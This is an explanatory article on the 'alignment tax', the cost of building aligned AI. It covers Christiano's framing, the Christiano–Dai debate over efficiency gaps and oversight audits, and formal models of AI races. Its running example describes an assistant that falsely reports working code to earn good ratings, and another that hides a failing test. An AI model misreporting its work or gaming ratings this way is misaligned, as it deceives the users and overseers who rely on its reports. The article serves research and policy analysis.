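# The alignment tax: reducing the cost of safe AI or paying it

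## What is the alignment tax, and what does it mean to reduce it or pay it?

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra money, time or computation needed to build an AI system that tries to do what its users want, or the performance lost in doing so, compared with the best system the same technology would allow if the developer ignored that aim. The term comes from AI alignment, the field of research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Because AI developers compete, they have a reason to release a less safe system if the safer one is more expensive, arrives later or works less well. In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described two ways to deal with this. Researchers can reduce the tax by making these disadvantages smaller, or developers and governments can pay it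 by arranging to bear them.

Suppose a company has trained a programming assistant that it could release on Monday. In tests the assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks, but it sometimes reports that its code works when it doesn't, because such reports earned good ratings during training. The company could instead spend eight more weeks and $5 million on further training and on checks for this behaviour, and then release an assistant that reports honestly and completes 88 of the tasks. These figures are invented, but the choice is realistic. Compared with releasing on Monday, the alignment tax here is eight weeks, $5 million and two fewer tasks completed out of every 100.

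Christiano uses "aligned" in the narrow sense of intent alignment, which means that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. An aligned system can still fail. For example, an assistant that misreads a request and deletes the wrong file may be aligned but not very competent. If it hides a failing test to win a good rating, it is misaligned, even if the rest of its code is good. Christiano has described this definition as very imprecise, since nobody has a settled way to establish what a trained network is "trying" to do. The tax is therefore harder to estimate than the example suggests, because the $5 million buys the checks that the company knows how to run, and these may not be enough to show that the assistant has the right aims.

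The comparison is with the unaligned baseline, the best system that the developer could build with the same technology while ignoring alignment. Monday's assistant only approximates this baseline, because a company indifferent to alignment could spend the same eight weeks and $5 million making the assistant more capable, and might reach 93 tasks. At equal time and budget, then, the tax is five tasks in a hundred. We can also describe the tax as the eight weeks and $5 million, but adding the five tasks to the eight weeks would count the same loss twice. An aligned system is "competitive" when it costs about as much and performs about as well as the unaligned baseline. Christiano said that he wants aligned systems to be competitive in this sense in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

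No authority collects the alignment tax, and much of it isn't paid in money. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research appears, warns that the word "tax" can mislead for this reason, and lists developer time, extra computation and lost performance among the costs. A government can set or abolish a real tax by a vote, but the size of the alignment tax depends on what engineers know how to do. A law can require a company to run the eight weeks of checks, but it can't make the same checks take only two weeks.

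The LessWrong entry describes two limiting cases. With no tax, developers lose no performance by aligning a system, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, they lose all of it, and must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. The entry places the real situation somewhere in between. Both cases cover only performance, which is narrower than the entry's own definition of the tax. An assistant that lost no performance but needed two more years of checks would count as untaxed on that description, even though a company with rivals would see the delay as a disadvantage.

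Some researchers think the tax could fall below zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the same site, argues against the traditional expectation that safe advanced AI must cost significantly more than an equally capable unaligned system. Whether a negative tax is possible depends on the baseline. If honesty training also made the assistant better at programming, a company that cared only about programming would use it too, so the best system built without regard to alignment would include it and the tax would be zero. The tax would be negative only when measured against a weaker baseline, such as the same assistant before honesty training, or the products of developers who have not noticed that the training helps.

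### Christiano's tree

Christiano gave his talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which met in San Francisco on 21–23 June 2019. He introduced the tax as a tension between two things he would want from an AI system: that it robustly tries to do what he wants, and that it is competent. The tax is the gap between them, or, as Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes him, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". His main slide, which he posted online in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), placed the tax inside a tree of problems. The upper part of the tree looks like this:

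- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
  - Make AI aligned
    - Pay the alignment tax
    - Reduce the alignment tax
      - Advance algorithms that are easy to align
      - Make existing algorithms alignable
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

Competence means that AI systems do their work well. Coping with impacts covers the problems society still faces even when AI systems are competent and aligned, and includes much of AI policy. This top-level division is still in use. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment*, an AI safety course text, also starts from "making AI go well", describes that goal as too broad and informal to work on directly, and treats alignment as one of several sub-problems.

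The branch for paying the tax aims to make actors willing to pay it, not to reduce it. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, divides this branch into persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate so that every member pays. In the example, the company's directors might accept the eight weeks even though a rival releases its own assistant on Monday. Or the rivals might agree that they will all run the checks, or a legislature might require them to.

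The branch for reducing the tax covers technical research, which can start from two places. Researchers can take a kind of algorithm that is easy to align but not yet good enough, and improve its performance. A program whose beliefs and decisions people can read directly might be a candidate. If it completed only 40 of the 100 programming tasks today, researchers would try to raise that number to 90. Alternatively, they can start from the algorithms that developers already use and look for aligned versions that are almost as efficient. For the company, this might mean an automated test that catches false reports in two days. Christiano went on to divide existing algorithms into those for planning, deduction and learning, and his own work was on learning. There he separated outer alignment, finding a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want, from inner alignment, making sure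 that the trained system robustly pursues that objective.

A developer will align its system if the tax is no larger than its safety budget, meaning the amount of usefulness, money or time it will give up for safety. Suppose safety checks take eight weeks and the company will tolerate a delay of four at most. Research that cut the checks to four weeks would be enough, and so would an agreement or a law that got the company to accept eight. A combination would also work, such as six-week checks and a board willing to accept them. LessWrong's entry similarly describes the aim of reduction as an extra cost low enough that developers would be willing to pay it, which need not be zero.

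Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, commented on the tree under Christiano's post and repeated the comments in his newsletter, *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019). He pointed out that the tax applies to alignment and not to competence. Money a company spends on making its assistant write better code is therefore not part of the tax, even if the better code is also safer. Shah broadly agreed with placing the tax there, because he thought getting powerful systems to have the right motivation was the major technical problem whose solution would specifically improve long-term safety. He hoped that a system with the right motivation would check with people before taking unusual and irreversible actions, which would make its other failures matter less. But a well-meaning assistant that fails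 to recognise an action as irreversible will not check first. It is also hard to separate a company's spending on alignment from its spending on competence, since one round of testing may find both honest mistakes and bad aims.

The slide showed no tax under coping with impacts either. Shah said this was for lack of space and expected that extra work would be necessary there too, though perhaps not technical work. He also noted that the tree splits policy into two jobs, improving the ability to pay technical taxes and improving the ability to handle AI's impacts, and that better coordination often helps with both. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in part for fear of misuse. Concerns about publishing it led researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which Shah classed as paying taxes, and to coordinate on when not to release models,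 which he classed as handling impacts. These classifications could equally be reversed, since a developer that withholds a model gives something up for safety. Neither is clearly an alignment tax under the definition of intent alignment, because a model that writes fake news on request is doing what its user wants. A good deal of what developers spend on safety goes to preventing this kind of misuse, and it counts towards the alignment tax only on a looser reading of "alignment".

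Shah's remaining doubt was whether the tree's upper levels, which do not depend on how an AI system works, would make as much sense for dangers from, say, very powerful deductive algorithms. The leading systems since then have been learned ones, which is the case Christiano mostly had in mind.

### Where the term comes from

Christiano gave the talk in June 2019, but sources date it differently. Wiktionary, which lists it as the first known use of "alignment tax", dates it to 29 August 2019, two months after the conference. Christiano posted the slides on 13 October 2019, and Shah shared them with a wider audience in his newsletter on 20 November. The transcript appeared on the EA Forum on 3 April 2020, according to the forum's page on Paul Christiano, and Shah's summary of it followed on 15 April. Many writers cite the transcript, so the talk often appears as Christiano (2020), *Current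 work in AI alignment*.

The idea is older than the talk. In a 2015 essay, Christiano compared the productivity of safe and unsafe AI and called the difference the "efficiency gap". In the talk, he credited the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had published a page in February 2017 on the claim that aligning an artificial general intelligence adds significant development time. Christiano's essay came first, so he may have been crediting Yudkowsky more for the image of a tax than for the underlying comparison. The phrase may well have been in spoken use before 2019, since a dictionary's earliest quotation is only the earliest its editors have found. In the talk, Christiano tied the phrase to the choice between paying the tax and reducing it, and the reference entries on LessWrong and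 the EA Forum still present it that way.

### Two uses of the term

Machine-learning researchers soon took up the phrase for something they could measure. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used "tax" to mean the possibility that aligned models perform worse than raw ones. They compared language models' scores with and without a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they reported that on two sets of Python programming problems the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did noticeably better.

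*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns this use into a formula:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the score on a fixed set of general evaluations, and the model before safety training is a pre-trained model that has learned only to predict text. With Monday's version of the programming assistant as the starting point, the formula gives 90 − 88, a tax of two points.

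In Christiano's strategic use, the tax is the total disadvantage of a safe system compared with an unsafe rival. This can differ greatly from the figure the formula gives. If the extra training had raised the assistant's score to 91, the formula would give a tax of minus one, even though the company would still have waited eight weeks and spent $5 million. The formula also uses a different baseline. It compares a model with its own earlier state, but no competitor is likely to sell a raw text predictor. A rival that ignored safety would still train its model to be useful, and might score well above that baseline. The benchmark figure also depends on which evaluations the researchers choose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, notes that the studies usually grouped under "alignment or safety tax" measure distinct aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring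 safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

Still, the narrow use grew out of the strategic worry. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022 how they trained language models to follow instructions, they wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it would give people an incentive to use unaligned but more capable models. Lost benchmark points are one part of the strategic tax. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, called that part the performance tax and listed it alongside the cost of development and the time that alignment adds before release.

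## Why would a smaller tax make coordination easier?

With a smaller tax, developers have less to gain by refusing to pay it, and those who refuse get a smaller advantage over everyone else. Christiano made this argument in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, a 2015 essay that calls the tax an efficiency gap. He thought social pressure and light regulation could probably make up for a small gap, but that a very large one would require drastic controls, which he doubted would work.

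### Efficient and safe systems

In the essay, an efficient system does its tasks as cheaply and as well as anything else that people could build with the technology of the time. A safe system applies its efforts as its users would want, and the users keep effective control of most of any money or influence it gains. A "system" can include people, such as a manager who has to approve each decision a program makes. That system may be safe, but as computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the manager accounts for a growing share of the cost. Christiano concluded that in the long run an efficient system can use almost no human labour. A safety method that relies on people will therefore carry a growing tax.

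He put rough numbers on both properties. Efficiency compares a system's cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same job, so if a safe system needs $100 for a job that an unsafe one does for $90, the safe system is 90% efficient. Safety is the fraction of the system's output that the user can expect to capture, with the rest going to whatever other ends the system pursues. For example, an AI bookkeeper with a goal of closing accounts quickly might do the job well but divert some of the firm's money into speeding up its own work, in ways the owner would never approve.

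In the simplest version of the model, output rises in proportion to efficiency. If E is efficiency and S is safety, each between 0 and 1, then:

output to the user = E × S

output to other ends = E × (1 − S)

Christiano noted that many futurists expect a system to be either almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe. The model still covers this case, because a 60% chance of complete safety gives an S of 0.6. He also warned against conclusions that depend heavily on the model, since many unsafe systems may not fit it.

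The two formulas imply that a smaller efficiency gap makes an unsafe system less tempting. Suppose a fully safe system is 90% efficient, so its user gets 0.9 units of output, while an unsafe but fully efficient system produces 1 unit and gives its user a share S. A user who cares only about their own return will choose the unsafe system only if S is more than 0.9. If the safe system is only 10% efficient, the same user will choose an unsafe system even if it diverts 85% of its output to other ends, because 0.15 units is still more than 0.1. If S is instead the probability of getting all the output, this user would accept an 85% chance of losing everything.

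Some users have other motives. Christiano mentioned people who share the unsafe system's values, people who welcome the spread of intelligence for its own sake, and people who accept a subsidy from either group. A small gap may not deter them, but it limits how fast they can gain on everyone else.

The size of the gap would not matter if nobody ever invested in unsafe AI. Otherwise, Christiano argued, it determines how strong the incentive to defect is, how much time there is to organise a response, how complete that response must be, and how much harm a failure does. All of these become extremely unfavourable as the gap grows, because resources invested in the more productive systems compound faster and people's share of total influence shrinks.

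The responses he had in mind range from informal to drastic. Researchers may prefer to work for projects that they think benefit people, which would slightly hinder unsafe projects and give safe ones better technology. He expected at least some of this to happen and thought it would make up for small differences in efficiency. Governments could also restrict unsafe AI or seize the resources it controls. If unsafe systems were only modestly more efficient, he thought, the most efficient jurisdictions could act without an international agreement, and their rules would need to hinder unsafe projects only slightly. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, international coordination would have to block them, a task he compared to nuclear disarmament, and he would be surprised if it proved strong enough.

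A single safety-conscious project might also be far enough ahead to get by with inefficient AI. In a postscript, Christiano considered the case in which AI goes from negligible to far beyond human ability within days or weeks. The first developer might then take over the world before anyone caught up, and a tenfold loss of efficiency might only mean that this took ten weeks instead of one. He thought this scenario unlikely, and such rapid progress would not help if a rival were close behind.

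He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap and was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He gave no data for these judgements, and they leave open the wide range between 10% and tenfold. Based on them, he advised researchers to aim for high efficiency without insisting on 100%.

### How a gap compounds

Christiano estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply the relative influence of unsafe resources by 30 to 1,000 every decade. The lower figure is based on average economic growth and the higher one on returns on capital. He did not state the growth rates, but they can be inferred. If safe resources grow at a rate r and unsafe ones at 10r, with continuous compounding, the ratio of unsafe to safe resources grows by a factor of e^(90r) in ten years. A factor of 30 then implies an r of about 3.8% a year, and a factor of 1,000 implies about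 7.7%, which are plausible rates for the world economy and for capital respectively. The estimate depends heavily on the compounding method, as annual compounding at the same rates gives factors of only about 17 and 140. Still, at the top of Christiano's range, unsafe resources that start as one thousandth of the total would make up half of it within a decade.

The same reasoning works for a gap of any size. Suppose unsafe resources grow at (1 + g) times the rate of safe ones. While the safe economy grows N-fold, the unsafe one grows N^(1+g)-fold, so the ratio of unsafe to safe resources grows by a factor of N^g. If 10% of resources are unsafe at the start, the ratio starts at 1 to 9. The table's second and third columns use N = 1,000, and the last column uses a growth rate of 3.8% a year for the safe economy.

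| Growth advantage (g) | Unsafe share at the end, starting from 10% | Starting share that would end at 10% | Years for 10% to become half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 9.4% | 5,800 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 5.3% | 580 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.35% | 120 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01% | 58 |
| 9 (a tenfold gap) | almost 100% | practically zero | 6 |

The third column shows how complete a social response must be. A government that wants to keep the unsafe share below 10% can tolerate a starting share of about 1 in 20 if the growth advantage is 0.1, but only about 1 in 9,000 if the advantage is 1. The time available is inversely proportional to the advantage, so research that halves the advantage doubles the time.

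A small gap gives society a long time only if economic growth stays moderate. If AI made the whole economy double every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years, and the rise from 10% to 78% in the third row would take only a decade.

The calculation also assumes that the gap never changes and that nobody switches sides, although a higher return would attract new investors to unsafe AI. On the other hand, it counts every resource invested unsafely as unsafe, while in Christiano's linear model the users of a slightly unsafe system keep most of what it produces. It also treats an advantage in productivity as an equal advantage in growth, which was later disputed.

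### The dispute over a 1% gap

In 2015 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early digital-currency proposal called b-money, debated the argument with Christiano in a series of online comments. They were discussing a design in which an AI acts as its human overseer would approve. Dai pointed out that a less cautious overseer could run the same design and approve riskier changes. Christiano guessed that this would make the system perhaps 1% cheaper, and probably less. He thought that the majority could easily cancel so small an advantage if it cared to, and he offered some measures, which he called wild speculation:

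- Governments could collect a very small ordinary tax from everyone and spend the money in a way that slightly favours safe projects.
- Regulators could force every project to bear most of the overhead of safety, for example by setting a minimum level of human involvement.
- Honest people might be less willing to trade with projects that they expect to be malicious.
- Designers could make the technology harder for unsafe projects to use, perhaps by leaving some oversight with the police or with themselves.

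He added that countries sheltering unsafe projects would gain so little that others could easily pay them to stop. With a 1% gap, the world could also wait, because AI technology would surely change in the meantime. He gave the figures in the first row of the table, a rise from 10% to 11% during thousandfold growth, and compared that growth to all the growth between the year 0 and 2015.

Dai thought 1% was far too low. If an AI invents an improvement to itself, an incautious overseer installs it at once, while a cautious one first wants to know why it is safe, in terms a person can follow. Preparing that explanation and waiting for the overseer to absorb it could easily take more time and effort than the invention did. Christiano replied that the overseer would ask for an explanation only rarely and at random. If the overseer checks one change in 10,000, an explanation can take a hundred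 times as much effort as the change and still add only 1% to the average effort per change. Other AI systems could do the first stages of a check. He accepted that waiting for human judgement might be the main problem in a fast-moving world, though he saw several plausible ways to shorten the wait.

Dai answered that even when no check came, the AI would have to predict each time what a check would conclude, and would have to keep stopping to ask about the overseer's values. Christiano expected the AI to act on a good plan without further computation and to prepare its defence only when a check came. Even a billion questions about values, he wrote, would not be a big deal for a whole economy. Random checks keep the work of oversight small when a bad change does limited damage. But if a single bad change could do irreversible harm, the overseer would have to check far more often. If it checked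 one change in a hundred, the same explanations would double the work needed for each change.

In a later discussion, Dai gave a more general reason to expect a large gap. He argued that a system aligned with complex human values will be more complex than one without them, and so will take more work to design, code, maintain and secure. Christiano replied that he hoped only to keep the additional work "sublinear", meaning that it would grow more slowly than the system itself. If so, the tax would shrink as a percentage as AI systems grew.

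Dai also doubted that anyone could enforce the measures. Safety is a matter of degree, so regulators would have trouble deciding which projects to penalise. An outsider might notice a project advancing faster than its resources would suggest, but this could have other explanations, and insiders can usually find a justification for skimping on safety. Someone could also copy a safe AI and remove the oversight. Christiano replied that regulators don't have to define safety precisely. They could take a project that is, for example, 99.9% safe, see what oversight it uses, and require the same of everyone or provide it free at public expense. Audits would only have to make evasion cost more than it saves.

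A calculation supports him on this last point. Suppose an auditor who catches an unsafe project confiscates its entire output. To make cheating unprofitable, the auditor must catch about one cheat in a hundred if the gap is 1%, one in eleven if it is 10%, and nine in ten if it is tenfold. Small amounts of cheating may be harder to see, as Dai feared, but the auditor can miss most of them and still make cheating unprofitable.

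Dai's remaining objection was that a 1% difference in efficiency can separate a profit from a loss. This would be even more true of AI, because few customers have a reason to use a system that is 99% as efficient as the best one when anyone can copy the best one. Christiano had already noticed this problem, and wrote that without it, waiting would seem almost completely satisfactory for a gap of 1% or even 5%.

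A small tax on efficiency can greatly reduce a firm's growth when its profit margin is thin. Suppose a firm earns $100 and spends $95. Cutting costs by 1% raises its profit from $5 to $5.95, a 19% increase. If growth depends on reinvested profit, the firm's growth advantage is 0.19, and over thousandfold growth an unsafe share of 10% would rise to about 29%. If the firm had spent $99, the same 1% saving would nearly double its profit, and the outcome would be close to the table's row for a growth advantage of 1.

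Christiano answered that profits are this sensitive only for a firm that sells most of its output to others. Regulators can find and restrict such a firm much more easily than one that works in secret. This answer is good where one authority governs the market but weaker where the firm can sell in countries whose governments don't care how it built its AI. He also admitted that the question was too complicated to settle accurately by theoretical speculation.

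Christiano and Dai disagreed mostly about the size of the gap. Christiano wrote that he would already count a large loss of productivity as a failure of his design, and Dai did not argue that large gaps are as easy to manage as small ones. Dai's objections do not refute the 2015 argument, but they make it harder to say which gaps are small. A tax of a few percent on a benchmark may still be a serious commercial disadvantage.

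### Agreements and races

Christiano discussed competition at more length in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If property were perfectly secure, cautious people could develop AI slowly and keep what they own. In reality, whoever advances faster tends to claim a larger share of the world's resources, even without a war. He saw two responses, coordination and technical progress, and gave the same two in his 2019 talk.

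But he added that most people want to be richer next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even with no competitors. He guessed that without rivals the problem would be about a third as large. An agreement among rivals doesn't address this impatience, but a smaller tax does, because even a developer without competitors gains less by skipping the safety work.

Christiano described an agreement in which each developer promises to meet a common safety bar, so none has to cut corners to keep up. The agreement could be an informal understanding among companies, a national regulation or a treaty between states. He was very uncertain whether such agreements were feasible, and pessimistic about any serious one that relied on trust alone. A company can hardly prove what it is doing without revealing enough for a rival to copy its research. Even if it showed inspectors all the code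 running on its computers, they wouldn't know whether that code was a cover for the real project.

Christiano saw two ways to handle this. Developers could keep working separately, admit monitors whom their rivals trust, and protect whistleblowers, which would require them to reveal enough information without revealing too much. Or they could accept that the information will leak and develop AI more or less jointly. The leader would then lose its advantage, so the others would have to compensate it, or it would have to accept the loss for the sake of a safer world. He expected this to be hard if the United States and China each believed it was ahead, and easy if each believed it was behind.

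Reducing the tax helps with only part of this. A company that joins an agreement takes on the tax and also exposes its research to inspection, which can harm it more than the tax does. If its secrets are worth billions of dollars, it may be willing to run another month of safety checks but still refuse to let inspectors in. However, a smaller tax permits laxer monitoring, as the audit calculation showed, and this may expose fewer secrets.

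The speed of AI progress also matters. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he expected a transition of perhaps a few years, in which many systems would already be almost as good as the first very powerful AI. Its developers would have little slack and could not be selective about which tasks they gave it. An agreement would then have to include several companies and their many users, and it would have to hold for years under ordinary commercial conditions. This rules out the easy solution in his 2015 postscript, where one leader could tolerate a tenfold gap. However, society could learn from many smaller failures before a mistake became fatal.

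In the same interview, he roughly guessed that if 10% of powerful AI systems were aligned, people would get about 10% of the value they would get if all were aligned. On this view, partial coordination is still worth having, as long as the gap is small enough for the aligned share to last.

The argument so far treats the size of the gap and society's ability to coordinate as separate matters. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano described several "saving throws", or chances to escape harm. Alignment may be easy, researchers may solve it if it is hard, and people may decline to build dangerous systems if researchers fail. Strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another, so a partial technical solution and a partial agreement may be enough together. But he noted that the failures are correlated, since an incompetent society is more likely both to leave the technical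 problem unsolved and to fail to coordinate. This means large gaps would tend to occur in the societies least able to handle them.

However, a large tax with a convincing explanation might produce more cooperation than a moderate one whose purpose is in doubt. Christiano said that people mostly don't want to build AI that will act against them, and that they can do more to prevent it when the evidence of danger is clear. In 2018 he had said that one reason to start technical work early was that finding out alignment is very hard would strengthen the motive to coordinate. He told AI Impacts that he might become almost as pessimistic as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute if he learned that the gap was huge and that nobody would ever have better evidence of it than they had in 2019.

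## Do formal models of competition support the argument?

Most formal models support Christiano's claim that competing developers are more likely to accept a small alignment tax than a large one. In several of them, though, the prize for winning affects this choice at least as much as the size of the tax. In others, under some conditions, a lower tax leads developers to build more powerful systems, so the total risk falls less than expected or even rises.

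### A game with two developers

A small invented game shows how the argument works. Two developers each choose whether to pay an alignment tax c or skip it. If only one of them skips, it also takes m times c from its rival, for example by winning customers with a better product. Each developer that skips causes an expected harm h to both of them. One developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival pays | Rival skips |
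|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | −c | −c − mc − h |
| Developer skips | mc − h | −2h |

Whatever the rival does, a developer that skips gains (1 + m)c and loses h, so it will skip if (1 + m)c is more than h. Both developers are better off if both pay than if both skip, as long as c is less than 2h. When both conditions hold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose h is 10 and m is 4. Each developer will then pay a tax of 2 or less without any agreement. Between 2 and 20 they need an agreement, and something has to enforce it. A regulator could fine any developer that skips, and the fine would have to be at least (1 + m)c − h. The developers could also enforce the agreement themselves if they play the game every year and each threatens to skip forever once the other has skipped. Skipping then gains (1 + m)c − h this year but loses 2h − c in every later year. Whether the threat works depends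 on the weight a developer gives to the future, which is 0 if it cares only about this year and 1 if next year matters just as much. Joint payment holds if:

weight on the future ≥ ((1 + m)c − h) / (mc + h)

| Tax (c) | Fine that deters skipping | Weight on the future needed without a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 65 | 0.93 |
| Above 20 | Not worth imposing | No agreement holds |

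Research that cut the tax from 15 to 5 would not remove the need for an agreement, but it would cut the necessary fine from 65 to 15. A lower tax would also help if the competition might end soon. If there is a 30% chance each year that one developer wins outright, the weight on the future can't be more than 0.7, because no one can be punished after the game ends. The developers could then sustain cooperation at a tax of 5 but not at 10.

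If the advantage m were zero, meaning a developer took nothing from its rival by skipping the tax alone, each developer would accept a tax of up to 10 without an agreement, instead of only 2. Reducing the reward for getting ahead can therefore have the same effect as reducing the tax.

In this simple game, the harm doesn't depend on how powerful the developers' systems are, paying the tax removes all the harm, and each developer can see whether the other has paid. The published models drop some of these assumptions.

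### Models in which a smaller tax helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, predates the phrase "alignment tax". It describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

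A high μ is equivalent to a small alignment tax, because full safety always lowers a team's score by one point and μ determines how much that point matters. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, so a team can often give up one point and still win. If μ is 0.5, a fully safe team always loses to a team that takes no precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the chance of disaster rises by ε. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With two teams and an enmity e of 1, the risk is 75% when μ is 0.5, 50% when μ is 1, and zero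 when μ is 2. With five teams, the risk is still 60% when μ is 2.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher μ reduces the risk in every version of the model. They thought μ depended largely on the technology and that people could do little to change it. The best option might be to direct research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This is close to Christiano's later idea of advancing algorithms that are easy to align.

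But a small tax gives less protection when teams know how they compare. If two teams can see each other's capabilities, the formula gives a 42% risk at a μ of 2, compared with zero when they can't. A leader that is only slightly ahead cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The model also assumes that there is one race with one finish line and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

Askell, who later measured alignment taxes at Anthropic, had earlier studied cooperation among AI companies while at OpenAI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

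- The companies trust each other.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others don't.
- A company gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- All of them lose a lot if none cooperates.

A smaller tax improves three of these conditions in the two-developer game. With h at 10 and m at 4, cutting the tax from 10 to 5 reduces the gain from skipping alone from 40 to 15. A developer that pays while its rival skips loses 30 instead of 50, and the advantage of both paying over both skipping rises from 10 to 15. The smaller tax does not improve trust or reduce the harm when both skip.

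Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that this may be wrong for AI. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may even wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the others' experiments. In their model, first-mover advantages cause premature deployment, which is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

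Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build the tax into their model directly, and they take the idea from Christiano. Developers buy computation and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computation for performance)^β

safety = A × (computation for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The number θ, called the safety tax, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

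Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If a developer doubles its computation for both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). At a θ of 0.5, safety rises by 19%, but at a θ of 1.5 it falls by 16%. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when they calculate how identical developers would compete. Cheaper computation makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. They also find that closely matched developers keep their safety high when θ is low, but skimp on safety when θ is high. This supports Christiano's argument, although θ isn't the whole alignment tax, because even when θ is zero, computation that a developer uses for safety can't improve performance.

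Their results are less encouraging about helping a developer pay the tax. A large enough subsidy can put one developer beyond competition and bring the chance of disaster close to zero. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to the developer that cares more about safety, because its rival may take more risks to keep up. As the companion post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* explains, a losing developer can still cause a disaster in this model, unlike in the 2013 race, where a team that couldn't win would give up and cause no harm. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simply changing prices.

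These results depend on the assumption that safety improves with computation according to a fixed formula. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence for this from AI safety benchmarks, but much less than exists for performance.

### When the prize matters more than the tax

In some recent models, making the tax small would help little. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each rival state's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. If alignment slows the growth of capability at all, each state cuts alignment to the lowest workable level. But the payoff doesn't include any harm from misalignment, so the model is like the two-developer game with h at zero, where a developer will skip any tax, however small.

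Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model that includes the harm. Two players are already racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes almost everything. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. If a player expects its rival to deploy anyway, waiting forfeits the prize without protecting it from the catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out of the decision, so even a very large one doesn't deter the players.

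Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins and his are already in it. What a player expects its rival to do seems to matter most, since a player that believes its rival will wait has a reason to wait too. If several companies release many systems over several years, each release adds some risk of its own, so the harm doesn't cancel out completely.

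The size of the prize also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The model sets a racing country's safety level at 0.85. If we read this as an 85% chance of a safe outcome and value a disaster at 0, racing is worth at most 0.85, even to a country that is certain to win. If two equally matched countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. Pausing together is therefore better for each country than even a guaranteed win in a race whenever W is below 0.3. With a larger W, racing may be the better choice.

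Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of shared danger. In the model, three AI companies divide their computation among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

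Spending more on safety while continuing to race would help much less. If every company had to devote 25% of its computation to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. In Gan's formula, five times as much computation makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, so the companies mainly need more time. But delay is the part of the tax that a rival can exploit most directly. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

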